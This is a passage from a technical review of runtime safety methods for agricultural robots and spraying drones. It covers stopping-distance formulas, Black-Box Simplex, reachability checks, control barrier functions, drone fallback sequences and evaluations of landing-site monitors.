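Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. That rise could easily be chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

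The monitor still reduced crashes at every stage, and the car with its monitor crashed less often at stage 5 than at stage 1. The simulation favoured the monitor, because false alarms could not cause crashes. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or 144 to 360 an hour at ten steps a second. Even at its best, the network crashed every few kilometres, so the figures don't carry over to real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can occur.

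The researchers conclude that developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network. A developer who measured the monitor's catch rate once, then retrained the detector every winter and updated only the detector's error rate, could underestimate crashes. In these simulations, combining the stage 5 network's crash rate with the monitor's stage 2 catch rate would have underestimated them by 39%.

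## How fast may the robot move, and what does it do when it can no longer be sure?

Monitors catch only some of a detector's mistakes, and sometimes catch them too late. A robot can partly compensate by moving slowly enough to stop within the space it can see. Its *safety envelope* is the set of positions, speeds and actions from which it can still avoid harm. Engineers also prepare a *fallback manoeuvre*, such as braking to a halt, for when normal operation can no longer be relied on.

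### How much distance a stop takes

The speed limit that Bansal and colleagues set for their lidar safety layer comes from adding up the distances a vehicle covers while it reacts and while it brakes. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, these are vt and v²/2a, since braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. With a margin m for errors, a robot can stop in time only if

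vt + v²/2a + m ≤ d

where d is the distance at which it reliably detects the obstacle.

Biardeau and colleagues put the delay at 341 milliseconds for the Grillon weeding rover with the slower of its two obstacle networks, and calculated the total stopping distances below. Each total is the distance the rover travels during the delay (speed multiplied by delay) plus its braking distance.

| Speed | Before the brakes act | While braking | Total |
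|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.17 m | 0.05 m | 0.22 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.34 m | 0.15 m | 0.49 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.41 m | 0.22 m | 0.63 m |

At full speed, the robot covers nearly two thirds of its stopping distance before it begins to brake. Halving this delay would shorten the stopping distance by 20 cm, while doubling the braking force would shorten it by 11 cm.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at higher speeds. At 2.4 metres per second, with the same delay and brakes, the Grillon would need about 1.7 metres to stop, or 2.7 times as much as at 1.2. The calculated distances imply a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s² at full speed. If wet soil halved that deceleration, the stopping distance would increase from 63 to 85 cm.

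These figures cover only the left side of the inequality, because Biardeau and colleagues don't report the distance at which their network reliably detects a person. With a 30 cm margin, and another 30 cm of travel if the rover waits for three alarm frames in a row, that distance would have to be at least 1.2 metres.

### What a longer range buys

The American tractor maker John Deere released its second-generation autonomy kit for tillage in February 2025 (John Deere, 2025). According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025), the new system extends the perception range from 16 to 24 metres and lets machines drive 40% faster and pull implements twice as wide. AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits* gives the new speed as 12 mph (5.4 metres per second), so the old speed was about 8.6 mph.

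With the same brakes and delay, and a small margin, 1.5 times the range can justify 1.4 times the speed, but only if reaction distance makes up most of the stop. The permitted speed would grow in proportion to range, by a factor of 1.5, if reaction distance made up nearly the whole stop, and with the square root of range, by a factor of 1.22, if braking did. The actual factor must lie between these two, and 1.4 is towards the top of that interval.

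If both generations of the tractor drove at the fastest speed that let them stop within their perception range, these figures would imply a reaction delay of about 3.4 seconds. That seems too long, so something other than stopping distance probably set the speeds. If the tractor reacted in one second and braked at 2 m/s², it would need 7.5 metres to stop from the old speed and 12.6 from the new one, both about half the perception range. With these invented values, the faster tractor would stop with 11 metres to spare.

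That spare distance may be smaller than it looks, because a sensor may not detect obstacles reliably across its full range. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the car was guaranteed to detect a 75 cm obstacle only within a fifth of its lidar's range. If Deere's cameras could reliably detect a kneeling person only within 12 metres, 12 mph would be too fast.

The cameras' distance estimates also affect the margin. A stereo camera pair measures distance from how far an object shifts between two images. For a given error in that shift, the distance error grows with the square of distance, so it is 2.25 times as large at 24 metres as at 16. Mounting the cameras further apart reduces the error but makes it harder to keep them aligned. John Deere replaced the pairs with arrays of overlapping cameras that correct each other's alignment in every frame. The company's *Autonomy will support Deere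 customers across agriculture, construction, and commercial landscaping* attributes the higher speed and the additional equipment to more accurate depth at larger distances.

With a wider implement, the tractor has to keep a broader strip clear, and a person standing beside the tractor is closer to the machinery. The formula doesn't account for either effect.

### People who move and places the robot can't see

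So far the obstacle has stood still. If a person may walk towards the robot at speed w, they keep walking during both the reaction time and the braking time. The condition becomes

vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a) + m ≤ d

At full speed the Grillon takes about 0.7 seconds to stop. Someone approaching at 1.4 metres per second covers a metre in that time, so the required distance rises from 0.63 to 1.6 metres before any margin. The hypothetical Deere tractor takes 3.7 seconds to stop, which raises its required distance from 12.6 to 17.7 metres. If the person is running at 4 metres per second, the tractor needs 27.3 metres, which is more than the perception range. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time the person reaches it.

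The same reasoning applies to space the robot can't see, such as the ground behind a parked trailer. A cautious planner sorts space into seen and free, seen and occupied, and unseen, and doesn't treat unseen space as free. If somebody could walk out from behind the trailer, the planner acts as if a person is about to step out at its edge. With the edge 6 metres ahead and no margin, the hypothetical tractor would have to slow from 12 mph to about 4.6 mph.

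In a tall crop, this rule would keep the robot from ever moving, so its engineers have to rely on something else, such as a closed field or a speed at which a soft bumper can stop the robot without hurting anyone.

### Keeping a stop available

A robot that isn't touching anything may still be certain to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the *constraint set* from the *safe set*. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule now. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which is in the constraint set but not the safe set.

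For a robot approaching a wall in a straight line, the stopping formula describes the safe set. A formula is much harder to find with curves, trailers and several obstacles. The alternative is to simulate a *backup trajectory*, the path the robot would follow if it began its fallback manoeuvre. The robot is in the safe set if this path hits nothing and ends in a state the robot can hold, usually standing still.

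A planner can apply this test to every move. It commits to the next piece of path only if the robot could drive that piece and still stop inside space it has already seen to be free. The robot can head for a goal far beyond that space, because new images normally reveal more free ground before it needs to brake, and it stops if they don't.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that small errors in the model add up, so a long simulated stop is less trustworthy than a short one. They also note that the simulation checks only separate points along the path, so it could miss an obstacle between them. At 1.2 metres per second, checking every half second leaves gaps of 60 cm, wide enough to miss a fence post.

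### Black-Box Simplex: storing a checked stop

In the original Simplex design, engineers must prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking each backup plan while the machine runs. Even the backup can then be a neural network. At every time step:

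1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to it, to make a sequence that should end safely.
3. A trusted decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the machine.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes that command from storage.

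A sequence of commands passes if it is *permanently safe*, meaning the machine breaks no rule while following it and then repeating the last command forever. For a ground robot, the last command is usually to stay still with the brakes on.

Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, decides every half second and brakes at 2 m/s², and its cameras reveal no new free ground. It travels 1 metre in each step and needs another metre to stop, so each new proposal to drive on requires 2 metres of free ground ahead.

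| Step | Free ground ahead | Result of the check | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 m | Passes | Drives 1 m and keeps the rest of the sequence, a stop |
| 2 | 2.2 m | Passes | Drives 1 m and keeps the new stop |
| 3 | 1.2 m | Fails | Starts the stop stored at step 2 |
| 4 | 0.45 m | Fails | Finishes the stop, 0.2 m short of the limit |

The safety proof shows that the robot always has a safe sequence to follow. The robot starts with a permanently safe sequence, such as remaining parked. At each step it either switches to another sequence that has passed the check or continues one that passed earlier. The proof holds even if both controllers output nonsense. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and uses the stored sequence.

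A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this proof, and the robot would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the backup controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

The stored stop can be unsafe if the map on which the module checked it is wrong. If a worker was lying on ground that the map marked as free, the robot may first detect them at step 3 and have no stored stop that avoids them.

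### Reachability: checking everywhere the robot could be

A simulation follows one path, but a robot never knows its position and speed exactly. *Reachability analysis* calculates a set containing every state the robot could reach within a given time, allowing for bounded errors and disturbances. If that set doesn't touch an obstacle, no errors or disturbances within those bounds can cause a collision in that time.

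For example, a rover's front bumper is within 5 cm of its estimated position, and its speed is between 1.1 and 1.3 metres per second. If it drives straight on for two seconds, the bumper could be up to 2.65 metres ahead of its current estimated position. A post stands an estimated 2.6 metres ahead of that same position, give or take 10 cm, so it could be as near as 2.5 metres. The ranges overlap, so the check fails, even though the best estimates put the bumper 20 cm short of the post.

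*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes such a check, built for a one-tenth-scale racing car. For each short slice of time, the program computes a box that covers all the car's possible positions. The boxes also include some places the car can't reach, so the check can raise false alarms. If computing time remains, the program repeats the calculation with slices half as long, which makes the boxes fit more tightly. If the boxes still touch an obstacle when computing time runs out, a safety controller takes over.

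The check assumes the car repeats its current command for the whole period, and doesn't require the car to be able to stop afterwards. A robot could therefore pass a one-second check while moving so fast that it needs two seconds to stop. On a farm, the period should be longer than the stopping time, or the check should include a full stop at the end.

Musau and colleagues also predict the set of positions that each of the other moving vehicles could reach, assuming that it keeps its speed and direction. That assumption is reasonable for racing cars over a short time but poor for a child or a calf. For someone standing beside the crop row, the predicted set would be little more than the spot where they stand. A safer set is a circle that grows at walking speed, reaching a radius of 2.8 metres after two seconds. With circles like that, a robot would stop for anyone working in the next few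 rows, so developers will want to shrink them, and each reduction needs evidence about how people behave near the machine.

### Control barrier functions: adjusting each command

Simplex designs switch from one controller to another. A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the robot safe. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets h fall, but ever more slowly as h approaches zero:

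dh/dt + kh ≥ 0

Here k is a positive constant, and some available command must satisfy the condition in every safe state. (The barrier certificates described earlier work the other way round, with high values for unsafe states.)

For a robot heading straight towards an obstacle, let s be the free distance left after the margin. A suitable function is

h = 2as − v²

which reaches zero when the robot needs all the remaining distance to stop. As the robot moves, s falls at rate v. If the commanded acceleration is u, then dh/dt = −2v(a + u), and the condition becomes

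u ≤ kh/2v − a

Take a robot moving at 3 metres per second that can brake at 2 m/s², with k = 1 and no reaction delay.

| Free distance left | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 31 | +3.2 m/s² |
| 6 m | 15 | +0.5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 7 | −0.8 m/s² |
| 3 m | 3 | −1.5 m/s² |
| 2.25 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² |

If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter does not change the command at 6 metres. At 4 metres it replaces the command with gentle braking, and at 2.25 metres it applies the robot's maximum braking. With a larger k, the filter intervenes later and more sharply. With k = 3, the robot could still accelerate at 4 metres.

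Distance alone would not work as h, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. The condition would therefore contain no u for the filter to adjust.

Researchers disagree about whether these filters prevent *chatter*, the rapid switching that can occur in Simplex designs. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the filters eliminate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter among the filters' main drawbacks, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, since Hobbs and colleagues' argument concerns a smooth mathematical model and a field robot has noisy sensors. Jäger and colleagues also warn that constraints can conflict and leave the filter with no acceptable command. The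 robot then still needs a backup manoeuvre.

### What the guarantees assume

All these methods take the obstacle's position as an input. Suppose a worker is kneeling 3 metres in front of the robot in the last example, and the detector reports only a fence at 40 metres. The filter calculates h = 151 instead of 3 and allows any acceleration the robot can manage. Black-Box Simplex would approve a stop that ends beyond the worker, and a reachability check would find no overlap. These methods guarantee that the robot won't hit an obstacle, provided that it detects everything within the distance the calculation uses. A lidar layer with guaranteed detection can support that condition on open ground, but not below a crop canopy.

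The guarantees also depend on a model of how the robot moves. Jäger and colleagues tested what happens when that model is too simple. Their wheeled robot had to stay within a metre of a planned path. At each step, the software predicted where the main controller's command would take the robot, and it switched to a backup controller if no backup could recover from there. The researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the software predicted.

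| Prediction time | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Breaches of the 1 m limit, real robot | Backup interventions, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.3 m | 11.4 m | 27 | 48 |
| 0.25 s | 1.2 m | 2.3 m | 36 | 58 |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 3 | 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0 | 70 |

In an idealised simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray more than 11 metres. Only the longest prediction time kept it within the limit in every set-up. The researchers chose these times by trial, so the robot's safety depended on tuning as well as on the proof. They suggest including wheel slip and slow actuators in the analysis. The experiment tested path-following on urban ground, and mud would probably make the real robot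 differ more from the model.

### Slowing, stopping and backing away

A monitor alarm doesn't always require a full stop. Most kinds of doubt change one term in the stopping formula, so the robot can recalculate its speed limit with the new value. Dust shortens d, wet ground reduces a, an overloaded computer lengthens t, and a poor distance estimate requires a larger m.

The table below does this for stationary obstacles, using the Grillon's delay, a 30 cm margin and an assumed braking rate of 2.4 m/s². The rover's calculated stopping distances imply about that rate at low speed.

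| Distance at which the rover can rely on detection | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 m/s |

If the alarm means that the camera's output is worthless, the camera's d is zero. Driving slowly is then safe only if another sensor can detect the same obstacles. On the Grillon, the lidar can still detect a standing adult, but only the camera can detect a person lying down, so slowing down isn't enough.

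Slowing down is most useful when the robot has probably detected something harmless. Willy Pell, head of Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, recalls that the first system had not been trained on insects, so at night a moth in the lights could stop the 40,000-pound tractor. If the tractor slows down first, it has time to collect more images, and a moth will usually have moved by then. But the tractor may delay full braking only as long as it can still stop within the free space.

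Widening the margin means steering further from a doubtful object, which works on a headland but rarely between crop rows. Reversing is the riskiest of the usual responses because someone may have stepped behind the robot since it crossed that ground. It makes sense mainly when staying put is dangerous, for example on a public track, and only with a clear view to the rear.

### When stopping is dangerous

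The methods above treat standing still as safe. On a slope, a robot may not be able to stand still. If the tyres' grip on the soil is μ and the slope's angle is θ, the best braking it can achieve downhill is roughly

a = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.4, braking falls from 3.9 m/s² on the flat to 1.25 on a 15-degree slope. The braking distance from 3 metres per second grows from 1.1 to 3.6 metres. If μ falls below 0.27, for instance on wet grass, the robot can't stop on that slope at all, or stay there if it is parked. A planner has to count such ground as unsafe before the robot enters it.

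The fallback manoeuvre has to include the tool as well as the wheels, because a running tool is another hazard. If a mower's blades take five seconds to stop, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 7 metres in that time. A flame weeder that halts with its burners lit keeps heating the same patch of ground. Hard braking can also make a towed trailer swing round.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend an *interlock monitor* for when the machine could calculate a fallback manoeuvre but shouldn't carry it out. For example, the automatic ground-avoidance system on F-16 fighters must not pull the aircraft up during aerial refuelling. It must also stay inactive if a part it depends on has failed, which is sensible with a pilot on board. A driverless tractor, by contrast, should usually respond to such a failure by stopping while its last good picture of the ground ahead is still valid.

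*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, by Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), studies a machine for which stopping is unusually hard. A humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power, so its emergency stop has to move it into a stable standing pose. The researchers define how stoppable a state x is as

V(x) = the probability that the stop, started from x, reaches the resting pose in time without a fall or collision on the way

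Nobody can calculate V exactly for such a complicated machine. The researchers recorded the robot's states while it picked up and delivered objects, loaded those states into a simulator, started the emergency stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. They then trained a neural network to predict the result. Most states were easy to stop from, so they sampled more densely where the network made its largest errors. The network can trigger a stop while stopping is still possible.

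On five new runs of a real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but misclassified 30% of those from which it would have succeeded. In the simulations, most failures occurred when the robot's upper body hit something as the robot moved to its resting pose. A tractor with a wide implement or a folding spray boom could have a similar problem.

Sun and colleagues' suggestion that a cautious setting satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of safety integrity level 2 is too strong for their evidence. The setting caught more than 99% of unstoppable states in simulation, but it also rejected 38% of stoppable ones, and the real robot caught a smaller share of unstoppable states. Ground friction also varies far more in a field than on a factory floor, and in another simulated test, raising the floor's friction cut the share of unstoppable states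 the network recognised from 89% to 75%.

The idea could still help with farm machines whose stops are hard to model, such as a tractor pulling a half-full tank across a slope. But the network is one more learned component that can miss a dangerous case. For a simple rover on level ground, the braking formula is easier to check and probably good enough.

### Returning to normal work

Slowing down often lets a robot pass the check that made it slow down. Suppose a rover needs 93 cm of clear ground at full speed, including its margin, and has only 90 cm. It slows down, needs less ground and passes the check, so the main controller speeds it up again and it fails. This cycle repeats, and the rover lurches along until the view improves.

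Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition. For the rover, that condition could be having at least 20% more clear ground than full speed requires for several seconds. Musau and colleagues' racing car returns to its main controller only after 30 safe checks in a row, which take 1.5 seconds. Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new sequence passes, so a developer who wants a delay has to add one.

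Jäger and colleagues measure how far the robot is from its path and intended heading. The backup controller takes over when the robot nears the edge of the region from which it can recover, and gives control back only when the robot is well inside that region. They also tried requiring the robot to come 10% or 20% further inside by this measure before giving control back, but that made no consistent difference, probably because the boundaries for taking over and giving back control were already far apart.

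A robot can measure its distance from a path directly, but it cannot tell by waiting whether a person who has dropped out of the lidar's view has gone. After the robot stops for a possible person, a human or a sensor with a view of the ground ahead must confirm that it is clear before the robot moves again. The check should also cover the areas close to the wheels and tool, because someone may have walked up to the robot while it stood still.

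## What changes when the robot is an agricultural drone?

If its camera becomes unreliable, a weeding rover can stop for as long as it needs to, but a drone hovering in place keeps draining its battery and has to land somewhere within minutes. This problem affects a growing number of farms. According to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Drones Taking Off in Ag*, drones treated 16.4 million acres in the United States in 2025, up from 3.7 million in 2023.

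### A heavy, changing load at low height

A spraying drone flies parallel passes a few metres above the crop, adjusting its height to follow the ground. The T100, a large model from the Chinese maker DJI, weighs 75 kg empty and 175 kg with a full tank, and flies at up to 20 metres per second, according to DJI's *User Manual* (2025). At spraying height, trees, poles and wires are beside or above the drone, and a person in the crop is only a few metres below the propellers. In the manual, DJI tells operators to stay more than 10 metres from crowds and animals.

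The load affects how hard the drone can brake. A multi-rotor drone brakes by tilting backwards, so that part of its thrust slows it down while the rest holds it up. If its maximum thrust is F and its weight is W, the hardest it can brake without losing height is

a = g√((F/W)² − 1)

where g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose the rotors can lift at most 200 kg, an invented figure. The limit is then about 5.4 m/s² with a full tank and 12 m/s² once half the spray has gone. Real braking would be gentler, because the drone needs time to tilt and some spare thrust to stay level. Climbing draws on the same spare thrust, so a full drone can't brake hard and climb hard at once.

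Spray and dust also settle on the sensors. The manual warns that droplets may affect the cameras when the drone carries extra sprinklers. It recommends cleaning the lidar's window at the end of each spraying day, so the drone may fly for hours with a dirty window before it is cleaned.

### What current models can detect

The T100 has radars facing forwards, backwards and downwards, a lidar and a set of cameras. With the relevant settings on, it tries to fly around an obstacle during an automatic route. If it can't, it hovers until the pilot takes over. In manual mode, it hovers when it meets an obstacle and doesn't try to fly around it.

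Wires are hard for all three kinds of sensor to detect. In the image from a camera with a 90-degree view and 1,280 pixels across, a wire 1 cm thick is less than half a pixel wide at 15 metres. It is also hard to measure the distance to a horizontal wire with two cameras side by side, because every point along the wire looks the same. Lidar beams can pass above and below the wire. Radar often does better, but a long, smooth wire reflects radio waves rather like a mirror, so the echo can miss a drone that approaches at an angle. This is probably why the manual lists sloping lines, and power lines at an angle to the flight path, among the objects that the radar detects poorly.

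The manual's camera warnings apply to a lot of ordinary farmland. They cover green surfaces, repeating patterns and surfaces brighter than 10,000 lux, a level that direct sunlight easily exceeds.

The table below compares the T100 with two older DJI models. The T50's figures come from DJI's *Online Customer Service* page and from the drone retailer heliguy's *On what conditions can the Active Obstacle Bypassing and Terrain Follow features*. The T10's come from heliguy's *What is the obstacle avoidance distance of the Agras T10?*. For contrast, the last row gives the specification that another retailer, Quadrocopter, publishes for a non-agricultural drone.

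| Drone | Reaction to obstacles | Stated limits for wires |
|---|---|---|
| T10 | Slows 15 m away, then detours at 6 m or hovers 2.5 m away | Covers objects thicker than 1 cm |
| T50 | Senses obstacles 1–50 m away at up to 10 m/s, and stops 2.5 m short | Retailer advises against automatic detours near electric or guy wires |
| T100 | Detours or hovers | Sensing may fail on power lines, so operators should mark wires when planning |
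| Non-farm drone | Senses power lines while flying at speed | 21.6 mm line head-on at up to 25 m/s; 12 mm and 21.6 mm lines together at up to 17 m/s |

An engineer could test the claim in the last row by stringing up a 12 mm wire and flying the drone at it. The T100's warning is useful to a pilot, but an engineer can't calculate a safe speed from it. DJI says that aerial surveys with the T100's lidar significantly improve wire recognition, but a safety argument would need the share of wires the drone detects after such a survey, at a stated wire thickness and distance.

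Distance matters because of the drone's speed. A drone that starts braking 15 metres from a wire and must stop 2.5 metres short of it has 12.5 metres to brake. From 10 metres per second, that takes 4 m/s² of braking, which the full drone in the example above could just about manage. From 20 metres per second, it takes 16 m/s², far more than that drone could achieve.

### How much one operator relies on sensing

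Drone Ag, a British company that sprays crops with DJI drones, has published part of its safety case, the structured argument that its flights are acceptably safe. Drone Ag's *Hazard and Safety Risk Log*, dated October 2024, scores each hazard by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, before and after further protections are added. These are some of the entries for its spraying drones.

| Hazard | First score | Revised score | Main protections |
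|---|---|---|---|
| The drone hits a structure and falls on someone | 10 | 5 | Trained pilot, drone kept in sight, no deliberate flight over bystanders, obstacle sensing |
| The control link fails | 15 | 5 | Automatic return at a height the pilot has checked, with obstacle sensing on |
| Satellite positioning fails | 10 | 5 | Checks before take-off, and a pilot trained to fly without it |
| The pilot is incapacitated | 10 | 10 | Automatic return, health checks before flying |
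| Someone walks under a spray that needs official approval | 20 | 10 | Pilot watching the ground, 50 m buffer from places such as roads |

Obstacle sensing adds protection against hitting structures, but the pilot and the rules about where to fly come first. For trees, Drone Ag relies on planning and the pilot's evasive action, and doesn't mention sensing. The log has no separate entry for wires. Drone Ag may count them as structures, or cover them in the flying procedures, which are in another volume.

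Sensing matters more when the control link fails, because the pilot can no longer steer. The score for that hazard falls by two thirds, but the log doesn't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the checked height. DJI's *T10 User Manual*, which covers one of Drone Ag's models, warns that the drone can't avoid obstacles on its way home if conditions stop the radar from working properly. If the link failed in those conditions, the checked height would be the only protection left.

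### Hovering, climbing, returning and landing

Hovering is the closest thing a drone has to a rover's stop. The T100 can hover for 4.7 minutes at full weight on a full battery, in light wind at sea level. In theory, the power needed to hover is proportional to weight^1.5, so the same battery would last about 8 minutes with the tank half full and 17 with it empty. When the battery is critically low, the T100 lands automatically. The pilot can steer during the descent but can't cancel it, so a drone that hovers for too long lands near where it stopped.

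Climbing takes the drone away from people and treetops but may take it into an overhead wire. If the T100 is below its preset return height when it starts an automatic return, it climbs to that height before heading home. The operator may have chosen a height that clears every tree in the field without considering a power line above the spot where the link fails.

Returning home requires a clear path, enough battery and a satellite position. The T100 can plan a route around obstacles that the operator has marked. If it meets an unmarked obstacle that it can't get around, it hovers, leaves return mode and waits for commands. If the link is lost, the operator can't send any, so the drone would presumably hover until its battery ran low and then land.

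The landing area must be clear of people. The T100 normally pauses 3 metres above its home point so the pilot can check the ground. With centimetre-accurate satellite positioning, it usually skips this pause. Accurate positioning puts the drone above the right spot but doesn't detect a person standing there.

Losing the satellite signal removes several of these options at once, which makes it a common-cause failure. The T100 then switches to a mode in which it holds its height but drifts with the wind. Obstacle avoidance is off in that mode, and automatic return doesn't work without a good signal. The pilot has to fly the drone to a safe place and land it by hand.

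Avoiding one obstacle can also cause a drone to hit another. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes Amazon's test in Oregon of an emergency-landing function on its MK30 delivery drone. Staff had deliberately left a cart in the delivery area, and one of them flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected that drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

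Something similar happened to the pilot of a crewed spraying aircraft in South Australia in September 2025, according to Australian Flying's summary of the official investigation, *Air Tractor was manoeuvring to avoid power pole before collision with terrain* (2026). While spraying wheat from 5 to 6 metres up, the pilot flew under one power line and straight towards a pole that held up the next. As the aircraft turned away from the pole, it touched the crop and the ground, and it crashed moments later. It was travelling at more than three times the T100's top speed, so its pilot had much less time to react than a drone would, but spraying drones meet the same kinds of obstacles.

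### Choosing a fallback step by step

Every fallback can go wrong, so a drone needs a rule for choosing between them, and its battery limits how long it has to choose. Suppose a fully loaded T100 is 200 metres from home with half its battery left, enough to hover for about 140 seconds. Climbing to a return height of 30 metres takes 9 seconds, flying home at 10 metres per second takes 20, and descending takes 10. Keeping a minute in reserve leaves about 40 seconds for hovering. The real figure would be lower, because climbing takes more power than hovering.

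A reasonable sequence after an alarm would be:

1. Check whether the drone can still hold its position. If it can't, the pilot takes over and lands on the nearest open ground.
2. If the air around it is clear, stop, turn off the spray and hover. Calculate how long the drone can stay there.
3. Use that time to find out what caused the alarm. If the pilot or another sensor confirms that the way is clear, carry on.
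4. Otherwise, back out slowly along the path just flown, at the same height. The drone has just passed through that air, so it is the least likely to contain a wire.
5. Climb only where a survey has shown that nothing is overhead.
6. Return home if the route is clear and the battery will last, with enough left to deal with one more obstacle.
7. If not, land on a spot that someone chose before the flight, after checking it for people.
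8. If the battery is nearly empty, land on the clearest ground within reach.

The T100's response to a lost link is much simpler. The operator chooses return, hover or land in the settings, and the drone does that wherever it is. A fixed response is easier to check than an eight-step sequence, and in an open field with no wires it may be just as safe. But near a power line, the best choice can change within a few metres.

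### Can hesitation predict danger?

A drone struggling to find a way past an obstacle may behave erratically before it gets too close, and a monitor could detect that behavior. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, using about 5,000 simulated flights. The drone ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with an add-on that steers around obstacles using a camera. A search program kept moving, turning and resizing box-shaped obstacles to make the flights harder.

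Three of the researchers then labelled 731 flights by hand, in two sets. They called a flight uncertain if its path became erratic or inconsistent, and unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to hit it. The researchers also built a monitor, called Superialist, to detect uncertainty automatically.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
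| Flights labelled | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Unsafe flights the monitor flagged | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights the monitor flagged | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |

The paper's abstract leads with the higher figures, 89% and 74%. In the first set, which had more varied obstacle layouts, the monitor missed nearly half of the unsafe flights while raising false alarms at the same rate. Farms are varied too, so the lower figures may be the better guide, although they come from only 25 unsafe flights.

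Superialist uses a single signal, the direction in which the obstacle-avoidance software commands the drone to face. The simulated drone had one forward-facing camera, so it turned from side to side when looking for a way through. An autoencoder trained on normal flight reconstructs each five-second stretch of headings. The monitor raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four overlapping stretches, 12.5 seconds in all, is too high.

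The first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds, on average, before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle, when it was only about 3.6 metres away. The drone took that long to get closer because it was moving hesitantly. A spraying drone flying steadily at 5 metres per second would cover the same distance in under a second.

Superialist would need a different signal to work on a T100, because that drone locks its heading throughout an automatic route. A more basic problem is that a drone hesitates only when it has detected something. If it misses a wire, its path stays smooth until the drone hits it. Hesitation could warn that a drone is having trouble among orchard trees, but it is a poor warning of wires. All the obstacles in these simulations were stationary solid boxes.

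### Choosing ground to land on

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compares monitors for a system that picks a landing spot from a photograph taken about 50 metres above a city. A neural network labels every pixel with a category such as road, building, tree or person. The system discards any spot too close to a road, car or building, ranks the rest by hazard and submits them to the monitor in turn. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

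Labelling a full-resolution photograph takes about a minute, so the network works on a shrunken copy. The simplest monitor runs the same network again, at full resolution, on the small patch around the proposed spot. Other versions add repeated sampling (Monte Carlo dropout) and a caution rule, which rejects a spot if the network is uncertain between a safe label and an unsafe one. The table gives the results on 70 unaltered photographs. Its last column shows how much each monitor lowered the average hazard of the chosen spot, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any monitoring, the system had already lowered it by 0.50 compared with opening the parachute immediately.

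| Monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected | Extra time | Further drop in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution recheck | 82% | 11% | 2 s | 0.14 |
| Recheck and caution rule | 90% | 19% | 2 s | 0.12 |
| Recheck and repeated sampling | 82% | 11% | 35 s | 0.15 |

Repeated sampling brought almost no improvement, and the 35 seconds it takes would use up most of the hovering time in the T100 example. The caution rule caught more unsafe spots but left the drone slightly worse off overall, because it also rejected more of the good ones. A false alarm mostly delays a rover, but it can make a drone reject its best landing spot and use a worse one.

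The recheck performed worse when Guerin and colleagues altered the photographs to imitate faults and bad weather. With artificial fog, it rejected only 66% of the unsafe spots, and with motion blur, it rejected half of the safe ones.

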